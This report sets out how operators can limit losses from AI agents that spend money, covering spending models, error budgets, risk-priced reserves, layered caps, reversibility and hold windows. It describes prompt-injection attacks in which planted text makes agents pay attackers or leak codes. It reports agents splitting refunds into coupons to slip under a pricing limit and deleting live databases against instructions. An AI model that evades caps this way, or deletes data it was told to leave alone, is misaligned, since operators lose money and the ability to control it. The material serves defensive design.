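At the best level of spending, the next dollar reduces the expected loss by one dollar. That level depends on how quickly spending reduces attacks' success rate. Gordon and Loeb studied two families of functions for this rate, *v*/(*αz* + 1)^*β* and *v*^(*αz* + 1), where *v* is the success rate without the spending, *z* is the amount spent, and *α* and *β* measure how productive the spending is. For both, they proved that a firm should never spend more than 1/*e*, or about 37%, of the loss it would otherwise expect.

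The purchasing agent with a 30% attack success rate shows how this works. Its potential loss is $50,000 a month, the amount it would lose if all 100 attacks succeeded. Assume that spending $1,000 a month on safeguards halves the success rate, $2,000 cuts it to a third and $3,000 to a quarter. This is a member of the first family, with *α* = 0.001 and *β* = 1, and the best level of spending is

***z* = (√(*αvL*) − 1) / *α* = (√15 − 1) × $1,000 ≈ $2,870**

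The success rate falls to 7.7% and the expected loss to about $3,870. Safeguards and losses together cost about $6,750 a month, compared with $15,000 in losses before. The company is spending 19% of its original expected loss on safeguards, well below the 37% ceiling. It now expects about eight compromises a month, and a loss budget of $7,000 would cover losses in all but about 1.3% of months. For the agent that already has a 2% success rate, the same safeguards aren't worth buying, because the first dollar spent would save exactly one dollar and every later dollar would save less.

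In the second family, a firm should spend nothing on information that is already very safe, or on information so vulnerable that protecting it costs too much. In one of Gordon and Loeb's examples, spending is worthwhile only when attacks succeed between about 10% and 70% of the time. If an agent is above that range, its operator would do better to take the task away from it, or reduce the loss each compromise can cause, than to buy another filter.

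The 37% figure has become a popular rule of thumb, but it depends on assumptions that often fail. One is that a firm can buy security a dollar at a time with no fixed cost. If a $900 safeguard would eliminate a $1,000 expected loss and can't be bought in part, it is worth buying even though it costs 90% of that loss. *Cost-Benefits, Incentives, and Knowing What to Do* (Shostack + Friends Blog, 2006) reports that Jan Willemson challenged the figure at a workshop that year.

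The model also assumes the firm is risk-neutral, meaning it cares only about average losses, so Gordon and Loeb exclude catastrophes. An operator can use the model for compromises with capped losses but has to impose its survival limit before doing the calculation.

The original model assumes that attackers don't respond to what the firm does. *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity* (2022) finds that when attackers also invest rationally, that model recommends too little protection in a wide range of cases. A risk-neutral defender may even do best to spend as much as the entire potential loss. An agent with access to money is probably closer to this second case, since attackers can practise on the same AI model and share what works.

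Finally, the model covers a single moment and leaves out bursts of attacks. In *A stochastic Gordon-Loeb model for optimal cybersecurity investment under clustered attacks*, Callegaro, Fontana and colleagues (2025) assumed that each attack makes another more likely for a while, and calculated how a firm should adjust its spending as attacks arrive. Adjusting spending this way produced up to 15% more net benefit than the best constant rate of spending.

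They also compared it with policies that ignored the bursts. A firm that started with no protection and expected 27 attacks a year, when the true average was about 61, lost between 7.6% and 11.4% of the benefit. A firm that had the average right lost at most 0.6%. For spending decisions, an operator therefore gains more from a good estimate of how often attacks occur than from a model of their timing. This holds only for average losses, which are all that the firm in Callegaro and colleagues' study tries to reduce. Bursts can still make a bad month much worse, so they matter more for the size of the loss budget than for spending decisions.

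### What to do as the budget runs down

Engineers who run large online services already budget for failure. Site reliability engineering, a method developed at Google, begins with a target such as answering 99.9% of requests successfully. The remaining 0.1% is the error budget. If a service receives a million requests in four weeks, it can fail 1,000 of them and still meet its target.

Google's *Embracing Risk* explains that the budget settles a recurring argument between developers, who want to release new features quickly, and reliability engineers, who know that every release can break something. Product managers set the target and a monitoring system measures the failures. Developers can keep releasing changes as long as budget remains. Since they don't want releases to be frozen, they become more careful when the budget runs low.

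A written policy sets out what happens at each stage. *Example Error Budget Policy* (Thurgood, 2018), a template by a Google engineer, requires a team that has exceeded its budget for the past four weeks to stop all changes except urgent repairs and security fixes. If one incident uses more than 20% of the budget, the team must investigate it and give at least one fix top priority. Disputes about the calculation go to the chief technology officer. Google Cloud (2018) describes a release freeze as a last resort and suggests milder steps first, such as moving some of the developers' time from new features to reliability.

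The purchasing company could write a similar policy for its $2,500 budget, counting losses over the past 30 days:

| Budget used | Chance of getting this far in a month at the assumed rates | Response |
|---|---|---|
| $500 (20%) | 86% | Find the planted text, block its source and search the logs for other orders that it affected |
| $1,500 (60%) | 32% | Test the agent again with the texts that worked, and check whether its model or its reading has changed |
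| $2,000 (80%) | 14% | Require approval for new suppliers and unusually large orders |
| $2,500 (100%) | 5% | Require approval for every order until someone has found the cause |

The last response could cost the company its whole saving of $2,000 a day if employees have to check every order. The agent loses only $500 a day to attackers even at a 30% attack success rate, so a full stop is hard to justify by ordinary losses alone. It makes sense if the company suspects a problem its estimates don't cover, such as a way around the cap. Giving up $2,000 for a day is worthwhile if it avoids more than a 1% chance of losing $200,000. Once the company knows the cause, it can usually lift the general stop and restrict only the affected suppliers.

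A used-up budget is also evidence that the estimates may be too low. A month with exactly five compromises is about four times as likely if the true monthly average is four as if it is two. The company should therefore recalculate its expected loss before restoring the agent's permissions, and shouldn't simply raise the budget to fit the losses.

Engineers also track how fast a budget is shrinking, which Google's *Alerting on SLOs* calls the burn rate. A burn rate of 1 would use up the budget exactly at the end of the period. *Alerting on SLOs* recommends paging an engineer when a service has used 2% of a 30-day budget in one hour or 5% in six hours. These thresholds work poorly for rare failures. A single compromise of the purchasing agent uses 20% of its budget, which exceeds both thresholds, so the company might as well investigate every compromise.

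Google suggests sending artificial requests to services with little traffic. An operator can do the same by planting harmless test attacks among its agent's orders. With 1,000 tests a month and a 2% success rate, about 20 would succeed, which gives a much steadier estimate than two real compromises. The tests can still miss newly invented attacks.

An error budget counts only the failures that are detected, and compromises are harder to detect than outages. A monitoring system detects most failed requests, but an attacker tries to make a bad order look like a good one. If the company discovers only half its compromises, it will record $1,000 of losses while losing $2,000, and will appear to be within budget. It should therefore fully audit a random sample of completed orders, and count any loss it discovers late against the budget at the time of discovery.

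Some failures don't belong in the budget. Google compares a contacts app that fails to load profile pictures with one that shows a user's private contacts to somebody else. Both could produce the same number of errors, but Google would consider taking the service down over the privacy failure. If the purchasing agent sends out employees' personal data, the company likewise shouldn't treat the leak as a $500 loss and carry on because $2,000 of the budget is left.

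### Charging each action against a reserve

A monthly loss budget triggers a response after money has been lost. *Insuring Every Action* (Chen, 2026) proposes charging for risk before an agent acts. The agent can't use a payment system or database directly. It sends each proposed action to separate software, which sorts the action into one of seven classes by its effects. There is a charge for changing records, destroying data, spending larger sums and making commitments to outsiders, but not for reading, adding a record or spending small sums.

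For each of these riskier actions, the software estimates how much more the company could lose from the action than from a safe alternative, such as preparing a draft for a person to approve. It adds a margin for error to get a risk price. If enough remains in a fixed reserve to cover the price, the software deducts it and carries out the action. Otherwise, it takes the safe alternative or asks a person. The deducted amount is never returned to that reserve, even when nothing goes wrong.

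The "authority frontier" is a curve showing how much of the agent's risky work the software allows at each reserve size, weighting each action by how consequential it is. Chen measured it in four settings. The retail and airline results come from replaying recorded runs of GPT-4o, and the database results come from replaying 360 runs of three newer models.

| Setting | Reserve needed to allow half of the risky work |
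|---|---|
| Simulated customer refunds | 289 units |
| Retail orders | 576 units |
| Airline bookings | 1,014 units |
| Database changes | 6,457 units |

The database required a reserve about 22 times as large as the refunds did. Reserves were larger where the most serious actions were harder to undo, from issuing capped refunds to deleting an entire table. This ranking is plausible, but Chen chose the prices and the tasks, so the figures don't estimate what a company would need.

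In the refund simulation, a reserve of 700 units allowed slightly more of the agent's authority than a fixed cap did, 77% compared with about 75%, and lowered the average loss from $287 to $147. Those losses include the cost of wrongly refusing honest customers, so the software couldn't score well by blocking everything. The simulation covered only five scenarios, so it shows that the method can work but doesn't measure how well it will.

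In the database tests, protection ended abruptly once the reserve was large enough to cover the worst action. With a reserve of 6,250 units, no run carried out a destructive action and the average loss was $227. With 6,500 units, 53% of runs carried one out, and the average loss rose to $947, about the same as with no protection. Chen also ran three models live on two database tasks. A reserve of 500 units prevented every loss in 30 runs because it was too small to cover any harmful action. With 6,500 units, two of the models each deleted an in-use table in all five runs, and the third did so in two of five.

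Agents could also get around an early version of the pricing. The software priced a $500 refund at 675 units and refused it when the reserve was 500. But it allowed ten $50 coupons, because each was small enough to be priced at zero. Chen fixed this by adding up what each customer receives over a period and pricing the total before releasing any of it. Agents could also get a low price for deleting a table by sending the command through a general-purpose database tool, until the software began to inspect the command itself.

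The proposal guarantees that total losses will stay within the total amount charged, with a probability the operator chooses. If the operator accepts a 5% chance of failure over 100 actions, each price must cover that action's loss with a probability of at least 99.95%. Chen had not yet checked on fresh data whether the prices met this condition. Attackers make the condition harder to meet because they look for actions the software has priced too low.

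The guarantee is also very expensive for an agent that does many small jobs. The purchasing agent places 20,000 orders a month, so the loss on each order could exceed its price only once in 400,000 times. An attacker compromises one order in 10,000, which is more often than that, so every order would need the full $500 price and the company would need a $10 million reserve. If the company pools the orders instead, a $2,500 reserve covers the losses in more than 98% of months, as long as the compromises are independent.

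A reserve makes more sense for a few large or irreversible actions. The company could leave routine orders under its monthly loss budget and charge the reserve only when the agent adds a new supplier or signs a contract. The company would still need other protection against data theft, since Chen's software charges nothing for reading and doesn't price privacy. The reserve also doesn't help if an attacker steals a credential and pays without going through the software.

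## How should spending caps be set and enforced?

One spending cap is rarely enough. The purchasing agent's $500 limit on each order would still let an attacker take about $333,000 in a day. An operator needs several caps, covering different periods, payees and groups of agents. It also needs software outside the model that refuses any payment that would exceed a cap, and it has to test that software, because a limit can be configured everywhere and still not work.

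### Five kinds of cap

Suppose a company manages 40 apartment buildings and gives each one an agent that pays plumbers, cleaners and suppliers. A session is one continuous run of an agent. The company could set these caps:

| Cap | Level | Attack it limits | What an attacker can still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per payment | $500 | One huge transfer | Make many payments of $499 |
| Per session | $1,000 | A burst of payments after the agent reads one planted text | Plant text that the agent reads in many sessions |
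| Per day, for each agent | $2,000 | Small payments spread over many sessions | Come back the next day, or compromise other agents |
| Per payee, counting all agents | $1,500 a week | A fake supplier that collects from many agents | Use several accounts |
| Per day, for all agents together | $10,000 | One planted text that compromises many agents | Stay below the cap for weeks |

Suppose an attacker plants text in an online parts catalogue that all 40 agents read. With only the cap on each payment, an agent that paid once a minute could send the attacker $30,000 an hour. The daily cap limits each agent to $2,000, but the 40 agents could still lose $80,000 in a day. The cap on all agents together reduces that total to $10,000, and the payee cap forces the attacker to spread it over at least seven accounts. If a person has to approve every new payee, the attacker must get all seven accounts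 approved first.

Attackers who know a limit will stay just below it. Twenty payments of $499 pass a $500 per-payment cap, much as ten $50 coupons got past an early version of Chen's pricing software. A cap on the running total stops this. A cluster of payments between $450 and $500 is also a warning sign. The company can also check a random sample of smaller payments so that no amount is certain to escape review.

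The company should count daily spending over the previous 24 hours instead of resetting the total at midnight. Otherwise, with a $10,000 daily cap, an attacker could take $10,000 just before midnight and another $10,000 just after. The attacker could also take the full amount every day until someone notices, so the maximum loss is roughly the daily cap times the number of days before then. If staff compare payments with work orders only once a month, the company could lose about $300,000.

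A shared cap also gives attackers a way to disrupt the business. Five compromised agents that each reached their $2,000 limit would use up the whole $10,000 and stop the other 35 from paying anyone. The company can reserve part of the total for urgent bills, such as repairs to a burst pipe, and let only a person release that money.

### Where to enforce a cap

A spending cap written only in the agent's instructions, such as "never spend more than $500", is unreliable because the model treats it as more text, and planted text can contradict it, for example by claiming that a manager has raised the limit. The model may also lose track of what it has already spent, especially across sessions. *Bounded Loops* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) cites a case from July 2025 in which an agent deleted a company's live database during a freeze on changes. The agent had acknowledged the instruction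 to leave the database alone, but no software enforced it.

The software that passes the model's requests to the payment system is a better place for a cap, because it can keep a running total and compare each payment with a work order. However, an attacker who steals the agent's credential can bypass this software, so the bank or card issuer should enforce a cap as well. *AI Agents Payment Authority Pushed by Walmart and Banks* (Cross, 2026) also recommends hard caps in the payment system. The agent must not be able to change either cap, for example by opening the bank's settings page and raising its own limit.

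*Trident* describes monitoring software that keeps a record of earlier payments, so it can refuse a series of payments that each stay within a cap but together exceed it. In its main example, an administrator caps any payment to a supplier on file at $5,000. A user can lower the limit for a task by asking the agent to spend at most $2,500, but nothing in the supplier's email can raise it. Once the agent has made the one payment the task allows, the software withdraws its permission to pay. A second payment needs the user's approval, and even the user can't approve one above $5,000.

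The cap matters in this example because the software has no trusted record of what the user owes. A false email could make it pay $4,999 for a $1,200 bill, although the money would go to the real supplier's account.

Simultaneous payments can also exceed a cap. If two agents each check a shared cap when $300 remains, and each then pays $300, the company overspends. The software can prevent this by handling one request at a time and deducting the amount before it sends the payment.

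### A budget limits how many actions occur, but not which

An attacker can spend the allowance before the operator does, even when the cap is well enforced. Dongol proved a result of this kind for monitoring software that permits a fixed number of calls to a tool. Each permitted call uses one unit of the budget, whether it comes from the agent's plan or from planted text, so the budget limits how many calls occur but not which ones.

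The Budget Race example shows why the order matters. The agent may send only one message. It looks up the user's calendar and a private reset code, then reads an email asking for a meeting and plans to reply with the calendar. But the email also tells it to include the reset code, and the model sends the code before it reaches the planned reply. The attacker gets the code, and the software blocks the real reply because the budget is used up.

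In Budget First, the agent sends the calendar before it reads the email. That uses up the budget, so the software blocks every message that planted text could trigger, whatever the message contains. The budget covers only one tool, so planted text might still leak a secret through another tool if the attacker could observe that tool's requests.

Dongol's examples concern leaked data, but payments can go wrong in the same way. Suppose one of the building agents, with its $1,000 session cap, owes a plumber $900. If it first reads an invoice with planted instructions, it may send the attacker $1,000 and leave the plumber unpaid. If it pays the plumber first, the attacker can steal at most $100. But the agent can pay first only when it knows what it owes from records that outsiders can't change, as with a monthly cleaning contract. For most bills, it has to read the invoice first.

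For those bills, the company can approve an exact payee and amount instead of a general allowance. Dongol proved that when a user approves exact messages, planted instructions can cause an approved message to be sent early but can't replace it with a different one. The proof assumes that the model eventually stops obeying planted text. If the same result held for payments, an attacker could only make the company pay an approved bill early.

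Resetting an allowance can also revive an old attack. In another of Dongol's examples, an agent loses its ability to send messages when it reads an email containing planted text. It regains that ability in the next round of work while the email is still in the model's input, and the attack then succeeds. A daily cap has a similar weakness when an agent runs continuously, because the same planted text can use a new allowance each day. Dongol recommends restoring permissions only in a fresh session, after the software has cleared everything the model retained from untrusted content.

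### A time limit that did not work

Bhardwaj and colleagues built software that runs agents in "bounded loops". An agent keeps attempting a job until its work passes a separate check that the agent can't alter, or until a budget that limits the number of attempts runs out.

The researchers also linked loops into larger jobs, in which a failure at a late step can send work back to an earlier one and restore its attempts. If step *v* allows *m*ᵥ attempts and the whole job allows *R* rounds of repair, then

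**most attempts possible = (1 + *R*) × (the sum of *m*ᵥ over all steps)**

A job with four steps, ten attempts per step and two rounds of repair can make at most 120 attempts. If each attempt can cost at most $0.50, the operator knows before starting that the job can't cost more than $60. This holds only because all the steps share one repair allowance. If each step had its own, two steps could keep sending work back to each other as long as both had budget left. A cap on the combined spending of all an operator's agents is useful for the same reason, especially if the agents can give each other work.

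Bhardwaj and colleagues then found that one of their own limits did not work. The configuration file for each of the 69 loops in their catalogue declared a maximum running time. The software checked that the number was valid and displayed it before each run, but compared it with the elapsed time only between attempts. One loop with a 120-second limit ran a single attempt for more than 300 seconds. It stopped only because the program running the agent had its own 300-second limit.

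This failure had also hidden the fact that most of the time limits were too short for real agents. In 65 of the 69 files, the limit was 60 seconds for ten attempts, or six seconds each. When the researchers timed 31 attempts by real agents, the median was 48.3 seconds, so a working limit would have stopped a typical agent during its second attempt. Nobody had noticed because the tests used a demonstration program that took about 0.4 seconds per attempt and never reached the limit.

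The researchers changed the software to enforce the limit during attempts. They also gave each loop 90 seconds per permitted attempt, plus a reserve in which the agent writes a note about unfinished work. The reserve counts toward the declared total. An operator could similarly reserve part of a trip's budget for cancellation fees, in case the cap stops an agent after booking the flight but before booking the hotel. The repaired limit still doesn't cover the final check, which can take as long as the loop itself, so a run can last up to twice its declared time.

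A spending cap can fail in the same way as this time limit. If software checks an agent's total spending only when a task starts, an agent with $1,000 left could begin a task and make fifty payments of $500 before the next check. Bhardwaj and colleagues suggest asking about every limit, "what test fails if I delete the enforcement?" When they removed their own fix, a run with a two-second limit lasted 60.1 seconds. An operator can test a spending cap on a dummy account with one payment above the limit, several smaller payments that together exceed it, and two payments made at the same moment.

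### Choosing the level of a cap

A cap should be low enough that the operator can afford to lose the whole amount, and high enough that normal work rarely reaches it. If normal spending is more than the operator can afford to lose, a person has to approve some payments. Otherwise, the operator can set the cap using records of what the agent spends when it isn't under attack.

*Trident* sets limits on information this way, and these work much like limits on money. The researchers ran their ReplanInject tasks without attacks and set each limit at the level that 95% of completed runs stayed within. They then estimated the effect of these limits on their recorded runs with attacks. The share of tasks completed would have fallen by 1 to 5 percentage points, depending on the model. The share of attacks that succeeded would have fallen by 0.5 to 1.4 points, assuming that the user approved every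 request. The true effects could differ, because an agent that saw a smaller budget might have planned differently.

That is a poor trade-off when attacks are rare. If an operator runs 100,000 tasks a year, 100 of them are attacked, and the limits reduce completion equally with or without an attack, the operator would lose 1,000 to 5,000 completed tasks to stop about one attack. This could be worthwhile if a compromise does thousands of times as much harm as an unfinished task, or if a person can quickly finish the tasks that the limits interrupt. A tighter limit of 32 bits stopped more attacks, but it reduced completion by about 5 points with GPT-4.1 and by 8 to 15 points with the other three models.

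The best percentile for a spending cap depends on how often the software applies the cap. A daily cap at the 95th percentile would interrupt honest work on about 18 days a year. If an agent places 20,000 orders a month, a cap on each payment at the same percentile would stop 1,000 of them. The operator might set that cap at the 99.9th percentile instead, which would stop about 20.

A cap based on normal use also lets an attacker steal the unspent allowance on quiet days. If the 40 building agents usually spend $5,000 a day and their shared cap is $10,000, an attacker can take about $5,000 on an ordinary day without blocking any legitimate payments. The company can reduce this potential loss by tying the cap to the value of open work orders, so that the agents have a small allowance when there is little to pay for.

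The largest amount on record is usually a bad choice for a cap, because one unusual day can determine it. Bhardwaj and colleagues based their 90-second limit on the 75th percentile of attempt times. That percentile was 72.5 seconds in both rounds of measurement, while the longest attempt rose from 177.6 to 270.6 seconds. Operators also have to check that their records are free of attacks, since undetected theft would raise the cap and allow more theft.

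### Budgets for information

*Trident* extends the idea of a budget from money to information. Each time the planning model receives an answer about outside text, chosen from a fixed list of *n* possible answers, the monitoring software deducts log₂ *n* bits from the budget. A yes-or-no question uses 1 bit, a choice among three suppliers uses about 1.58, and a count from 0 to 7 uses 3. The deduction is the same whichever answer comes back, so the remaining balance does not reveal the answer.

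A second budget covers feedback. The software deducts 1 bit when the planning model learns whether an action succeeded, if information the model hasn't seen could have affected the result. If a budget has too few bits left for a request, the software refuses it, and the user can't override the refusal. The limits at the 95th percentile were 39 to 88 bits for answers and 10 to 23 bits for feedback, depending on the model.

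An agent with a bit budget still needs a spending cap in dollars, which directly limits financial loss. Even a single yes-or-no answer can trigger a harmful payment that the rules permit, and the bit budget doesn't count values that the planning model never sees, such as the amount on an invoice.

These budgets measure the information that influences the agent's plan, and they don't limit what the agent reveals. When an agent accepts a meeting invitation, for example, the sender learns that the user is free at that time. *Trident* suggests that a future version could give each recipient a separate budget for such disclosures. This might suit an agent that chooses among a few standard replies. It would be much harder to use with an agent that writes its own emails, because a ten-digit account number contains only about 33 bits and would easily fit in an ordinary paragraph, and the result of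 a medical test may take only one bit.

### What payment products limited in late 2026

Some of the newest products rely on a person to approve each purchase. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) announced a wallet that lets agents pay without seeing the user's card details. It launched in November for ChatGPT Pro subscribers in the United States. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Wallet With Amex, Mastercard and Visa* (2026), the user reviews the items, the total and the card, then approves the purchase with a security check such as a fingerprint scan. The card network then issues a substitute card number for the payment.

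The substitute number protects the real card details, and the security check stops an agent from buying things in secret. But approving purchases one at a time doesn't limit their total, so a user who approves ten bad purchases without reading them pays for all ten. According to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Wallet, Letting AI Agents Pay for Purchases* (2026), OpenAI expects that users will eventually let agents buy things within set spending limits, categories or time periods. Users would then depend much more on how well the software enforces those limits.

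Google's Agent Payments Protocol records what a user asked for and approved in a cryptographically signed statement called a mandate. Wagman (2026), in *Your AI agent has a wallet. Who answers for its decisions?*, explains that a signature can prove what the user authorised but not that the agent understood it. In Wagman's example, a user gives an agent $5,000 to plan a family holiday. The agent stays within the budget but books nonrefundable flights for the wrong weekend and a hotel 40 minutes from the beach. An attacker could exploit the same freedom by planting text that steers the agent to an overpriced hotel. Wagman wants mandates to include conditions such as "nothing nonrefundable without asking me", which would limit the kind of purchase as well as its price.

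Virtual cards limit what an agent or a thief can do with a card number. A single-use card, for example, stops working after one payment. Cross reports that FIS, a large payments processor, called in October for virtual cards made for agents, with spending limits, lists of permitted merchants and automatic expiry. These restrictions apply to each card separately, so an agent that can request as many $200 single-use cards as it likes has no limit on its total spending. The operator therefore also needs to cap the total value of the cards that the software can issue.

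Walmart has announced spending limits for AI agents, but they cover only purchases from Walmart. Walmart's *Making It Possible for Agents to Shop on Behalf of Customers* (2026) introduced Agent Profiles, which customers use to register their AI assistants. The company planned to launch them within a month of its October 21 announcement. The Straits Times' *Walmart launches tools for AI agents to shop for customers* (2026) reports that customers will be able to approve every purchase or let an agent buy on its own up to a limit such as $50, $100 or $200. They can delete a profile at any time. A customer should check whether the limit applies to each purchase or to total spending, because a $200 limit per purchase would let an agent make twenty $200 purchases. Each assistant has a separate profile, so even if the limit is a total, three assistants with $200 limits could spend $600.

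Other companies have in effect set the cap at zero for outside agents. The Straits Times reports that Amazon blocks them from its shop. Cross writes that JPMorgan Chase, Citigroup, Bank of America and Charles Schwab let the agents read account information but not move money.

None of these limits caps an agent's total spending across several shops, cards and wallets. An operator can cap the total by paying for all agent purchases from a separate account with a small balance and no overdraft. A person should top it up by hand, because an automatic transfer from the main account whenever the balance runs low would remove the cap.

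## Which actions must be reversible, and what makes them so?

A spending cap limits how much an attacker can take, but it doesn't recover the money already taken or help with a deleted database or an email sent to the wrong person. To recover from those, an operator must be able to undo what its agent did. Undoing the action lowers the loss from each compromise, but only if the action is still reversible when someone discovers the problem.

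### Can anyone undo it, who, and for how long?

An operator that calls an action reversible should be able to say who can undo it and for how long. A firm can restore a deleted file without outside help for as long as it keeps a backup, but it can recover a payment to the wrong supplier only if the supplier or a bank cooperates.

*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three requirements for restoring something exactly. Someone must have recorded the earlier state in full, the person or program undoing the action must have the authority to restore that state without help, and no outsider may have seen, received or acted on the change. An audit log that shows a supplier's old bank details meets only the first requirement. Where exact restoration is impossible, the operator may still be able to compensate, which means reaching an acceptable result at a known cost, for example by cancelling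 an order for a fee.

Waghmare and Sufi also labelled 536 tools that agents can use, judging that 333 change nothing and that 115 of the other 203 do something irreversible. The labels are rough. When Sufi reviewed 148 of them with an AI model's help, only 75 of the new ratings matched the originals. In 67 of the other 73 cases, Sufi rated the tool's effects as harder to undo. An operator that relies on someone else's labels should therefore check the ones that let an agent act alone.

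A backup can undo a change only until the backup expires. Railway, a cloud hosting company, keeps daily backups for 6 days, weekly ones for 27 and monthly ones for 89, according to its *Backups* page. If a customer with daily and weekly backups discovers a bad change after ten days, every daily copy from before the change has expired. The best remaining copy could be a week older than the change, so restoring it could also lose a week of good work.

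### Twelve classes of action

*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, working draft, September 2026) proposes a standard way for banks to describe what an agent may do. It sorts actions into twelve classes, graded by reversibility and consequence.

| Class | Example | Reversibility |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Read | Look up transactions | Not applicable |
| 2. Analyse | Calculate a score | Not applicable |
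| 3. Draft for a person | Write a memo | Fully reversible |
| 4. Recommend | Suggest which case comes first | Fully reversible |
| 5. Write internally | Add a case note | Reversible |
| 6. Commit internally | Close a case | Semi-reversible |
| 7. Communicate externally | Notify a customer | Hard to reverse |
| 8. Make a bounded transaction | Block a card, or trade within a cancellation window | Partially reversible |
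| 9. Move funds | Release a wire transfer | Irreversible |
| 10. File with a regulator | Report suspicious activity | Irreversible, with legal effect |
| 11. Change access or infrastructure | Alter permissions | Irreversible, and increases other risks |
| 12. Delegate | Create another agent | Increases other risks |

The classes help an operator decide where an agent's authority should stop. In one of Hsu and colleagues' examples, a coding agent may propose a change to a program (class 5), but a person has to approve the merge (class 6).

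The order is less reliable for individual actions. The list puts a sent email before a wire transfer, which seems right if the email gives a customer the wrong appointment time, since a second email mostly fixes that. If the email contains another customer's medical file, no later message can fix it, whereas a bank can sometimes stop or return a transfer. A transfer between two of the firm's own accounts is even easier to reverse. Waghmare and Sufi are stricter about email and treat any deliberate delivery of content to outsiders as irreversible. That suits the medical file but would require a person to approve many harmless appointment reminders.

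Reading is another hard case, because an agent can leak data merely by loading a web page. Hsu and colleagues give reading no reversibility grade, but they note in a footnote that data leaks are out of scope. Xu and colleagues' risk score for insurers has a similar gap. It multiplies an action's other risks by its irreversibility, so reading scores zero.

An administrator can restore an old permission setting in seconds, but that doesn't undo what someone did with the extra access in the meantime.

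The class is therefore only a starting point, and the operator also has to consider the recipient, the content and what the action makes possible. The operator should judge a series of actions by the one that is hardest to undo, which is how *POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) scores an agent's plans. For example, reading a customer list, writing a summary and emailing it to a stranger should count as irreversible, even though only the last step is.

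### Ways to make an action reversible

An operator usually has to prepare to undo an action before the agent takes it. *CoAgent* (2026), a design for running several agents at once, gives each tool a preparation step that saves whatever a later reversal would need, such as a copy of a database's structure and contents before deleting it. The design marks external email and payments as unrecoverable because no preparation makes them reversible. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep memories between tasks, reports that rollback is the rarest capability it examined, and that undoing effects outside the agent is even rarer.

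An operator can make emails and payments reversible by delaying them. An email the agent writes can stay in an outbox until a person releases it or a set time passes. With delayed settlement, the agent orders a payment today and the money moves tomorrow, so the firm can cancel it before then without anyone else's help. These holds work well because the recipient hasn't received anything yet, but they also delay every legitimate email and payment.

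An operator can save copies of its own data, called snapshots, but restoring one can destroy good work that people did after the copy was made. In some of Waghmare and Sufi's tests, someone edited a file after the agent had changed it. Restoring the whole file erased the later edit every time. Software that removed only the agent's change kept the later edit if it was in a different paragraph. If both changes were on the same line, the software stopped and left the file alone. So the longer a compromise goes unnoticed, the more good work an operator may have to give up to reverse it.

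Restoring the data leaves the agent's context unchanged. *Revisable by Design* (2026) distinguishes the changes an agent has made in the world from the information in its context. An operator who restores a database should therefore also start a fresh session, as when restoring an agent's permissions.

Soft deletion hides deleted data at first and erases it only after a waiting period. It protects data only when the deletion goes through a route that uses it. In April 2026, a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental firms, along with the backups stored with it, in a single request, causing a 30-hour outage, according to Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*. Railway, which hosted the database, gave people 48 hours to undo such a deletion if they made it on its website, according to Abdelwahab's *Your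 AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. The agent had used Railway's API, where the same deletion was immediate.

Railway recovered the data, extended the 48-hour delay to the API and began delaying the deletion of backups. But a command run inside the database can still erase the data immediately, because the delay applies to deleting the storage, not its contents. In a support thread titled *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, a customer who had lost data that way asked for the same recovery PocketOS had received and learned that the two cases were very different. An operator should test that it can undo changes made through every route its agent can use.

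The agent also must not be able to delete the backup. In *Claude Deleted Files Including a Professor's Law Notes*, Cross (2026) reports that Claude deleted a Chicago law professor's syllabus and a year of lecture notes in November while renumbering pages. The professor got them back only because Dropbox kept earlier versions where Claude couldn't reach them.

Finally, an operator can offset an action with a compensating transaction, such as a refund for a wrong charge. In 1987, database researchers developed a method for long jobs called a saga. Each step has a compensating step, and if a later step fails, the software runs the compensating steps for the completed steps in reverse order. An agent that has booked a flight and then can't find a hotel would cancel the flight and pay the cancellation fee.

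Compensating for an action usually leaves some of its effects in place. *Task-State Governance* (2026) gives the example of a mistaken notification followed by a cancellation message, both of which the recipients still see. The paper proposes an undo screen that marks the effects it can't reverse, so that users don't count on reversing them.

Requiring every action to be reversible can reduce how much work agents complete. Kang and colleagues tested software that blocks changes that can't be undone reliably enough, using six models on simulated customer service tasks. On airline tasks, the four weaker models scored higher with the software and the two strongest scored lower. On retail tasks, five of the six scored lower, and the average score of gpt-oss-120B fell from 0.455 to 0.213 out of 1. The scores measure completed work, not prevented harm, so blocking some of that work may have been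 worthwhile. Even so, an operator should require reversibility only for actions that could do serious damage.

### The reversal window and the time to detection

The reversal window is the time during which someone can still undo an action. It has to be longer than the time it takes to discover a compromise. Suppose a company holds its agent's payments for 24 hours and discovers compromises after 12 hours on average. Some compromises could still take more than 24 hours to discover, and by then the company could no longer cancel the earliest payments.

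If a compromise is equally likely to come to light in every hour that it remains hidden, detection times follow an exponential distribution. With a hold of *H* hours and an average detection time of *μ* hours,

**share of compromises discovered too late = *e*^(−*H*/*μ*)**

For the company, this is *e*⁻², or about 14%. To reduce it to 1%, the company would need a hold of 12 × ln 100, or about 55 hours.

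Real detection times may be more uneven. Perhaps alarms reveal 80% of compromises after an average of 2 hours, and the other 20% take an average of 52 hours because someone has to notice a discrepancy in the accounts. The overall average is still 12 hours, but long holds work much less well:

| Length of hold | Discovered too late, one exponential distribution | Discovered too late, mixture of fast and slow |
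|---|---|---|
| 12 hours | 37% | 16% |
| 24 hours | 14% | 13% |
| 48 hours | 1.8% | 7.9% |
| 72 hours | 0.2% | 5.0% |
| 7 days | Less than 0.001% | 0.8% |

An operator should therefore set the hold by its slowest detections rather than its average. It should count compromises it discovered by accident months later, and remember that its records omit those it never discovered. The hold also has to allow time to respond. If the operator needs four hours to cancel a payment after an alarm, a 24-hour hold leaves only 20 hours to detect the compromise, and the share it misses rises from 14% to 19% under the simple exponential assumption.

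If the company can cancel any order during a 24-hour hold and detection takes 12 hours on average, the purchasing agent's expected loss falls from $1,000 a month to about $135. Halving the average detection time to 6 hours would reduce the loss to about $18. Doubling the hold to 48 hours would do the same but delay all 20,000 monthly orders by another day.

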